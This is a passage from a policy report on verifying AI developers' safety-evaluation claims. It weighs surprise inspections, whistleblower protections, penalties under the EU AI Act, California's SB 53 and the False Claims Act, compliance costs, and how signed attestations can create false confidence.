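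Surprise inspections work because a falsifier has no time to prepare. If the regulator visits a random tenth of data centres each quarter, each one has a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of at least one visit in two years. An inspector could choose a running server, compute the digests of the weights it has loaded and compare them with Birch's report. The inspector could also ask for the raw test results before anyone can invent them. But a visit to Alder's offices won't reveal a copy of the weights on a drive in somebody's home.

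Employees can report things that leave no record. An Alder engineer may know about the three failed evaluations, and a colleague may have seen the host's administrator take the files. In June 2024, a group that included current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter said that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

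Whistleblowers also raise false alarms. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that people increasingly use AI to search public data for possible fraud against the US government. The resulting surge in complaints exposes more companies to allegations that may be false. A protected report should start an investigation, and signed records can then help investigators decide whom to believe.

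### Penalties for false statements

Signatures are more useful when false statements have legal consequences, because a signer can't easily deny having made a signed statement. The main laws differ greatly in what they cover and how much a company can lose.

| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a provider gives the European Commission on request | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
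| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Such information given to national authorities or notified bodies on request | 1 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small companies) |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
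| US False Claims Act | Knowingly false claims for payment by the federal government | Three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim |

The maximum European penalty for a general-purpose AI developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is the same for every large developer, although a company that made several false statements could pay it several times. Amendments reduced the SB 53 maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

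SB 53 has other gaps. As passed by the California Legislature, the bill bans false statements about catastrophic risk by any "frontier developer", meaning one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But its penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so Alder might escape a penalty if it had honestly relied on a false report from Birch. The ban would not cover Birch, which evaluates models but doesn't train them.

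Whether a fine deters a company also depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a false pass is worth $20 million to Alder and the regulator detects one falsification in ten. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for cheating to lose money on average. If better safeguards raised detection to nine in ten, a fine of about $22 million would be enough. A single $1 million fine is too small in both cases, though Alder might also fear losing its customers.

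The False Claims Act applies only when federal money is involved, so it would matter if Alder sold its model to a US agency. A whistleblower can bring a case on the government's behalf and normally receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. On 3 November 2026, the aerospace contractor ILC Dover agreed to pay $13 million to settle a whistleblower's case alleging that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC Dover did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had resolved the problems before the settlement. *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (Whistleblower Law Collaborative, 2026), an announcement from the whistleblower's lawyers, calls the sum a record for a cybersecurity case under the Act. The whistleblower's normal share would be $1.95 million to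 $3.9 million, which could persuade an employee to take a considerable risk.

Other settlements are much smaller. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over similar allegations, according to the Justice Department's September announcement, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). Neither case concerned an AI model, but an AI supplier that falsely said it met a federal contract's security requirements could face the same kind of claim.

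### Do layers cost small developers too much?

A safeguard with a fixed price weighs most heavily on small companies. A $200,000 outside evaluation would take 20 percent of annual revenue from a start-up that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.04 percent from a company that earns $500 million. Large developers could therefore welcome expensive rules that keep out competitors.

However, the cost varies greatly between safeguards. Software for signing and hashing models is free, and the checks take little time. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate that applies written policies to AI agents' use of software tools. Having a leading model turn one policy into rules cost $1.02, and checking each action took about 3 millionths of a second. A gate for model releases would need more evidence, but applying its rules should be similarly cheap. Most of the expense comes from producing the evidence, especially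 evaluations, repeated tests and inspections. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting several attestations may be disproportionate for routine operations.

Regulators can therefore require signatures and digests from everyone and reserve the expensive safeguards for models that could do serious harm. Revenue is a poor guide to that harm, because a small company can download a powerful open model and train away its built-in protections. Exempting small companies altogether would also give a larger developer a reason to release a risky model through a small partner. A public fund for evaluations would deal with the cost more directly and make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test.

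### Does cryptographic evidence make false statements more believable?

A green tick beside Birch's report confirms only that the signature is valid, but an official may assume that the contents are true. Suppose the regulator receives 100 reports, of which 90 are true, 2 are forged, and 8 are false but were really signed by the named evaluators. Checking signatures removes the two forgeries. Of the 98 reports left, 8 are false, so the risk of relying on a false report falls only from 10 percent to 8.2 percent.

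The regulator might drop a better safeguard because the signatures look reassuring. Suppose re-running a sample of each test exposes 60 percent of the false reports.

| Checks | Share of accepted reports that are untrue |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Signatures only | 8.2% |
| Re-runs only | 4.3% |
| Both | 3.4% |

A regulator that replaced re-runs with signatures would feel more confident, but its risk would nearly double, from 4.3 to 8.2 percent. Buyers made a similar mistake if they took the audit firms' signatures on Delve's reports as proof that somebody had tested the controls.

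This is a good reason to change how software presents its results. Signing is still worthwhile, because it reduces the risk when the regulator keeps its other checks. The regulator's software could replace "verified" with "Birch signed this report on 20 March. Nobody has repeated the test." A release gate could also block any high-risk model whose evidence consists only of signed statements.
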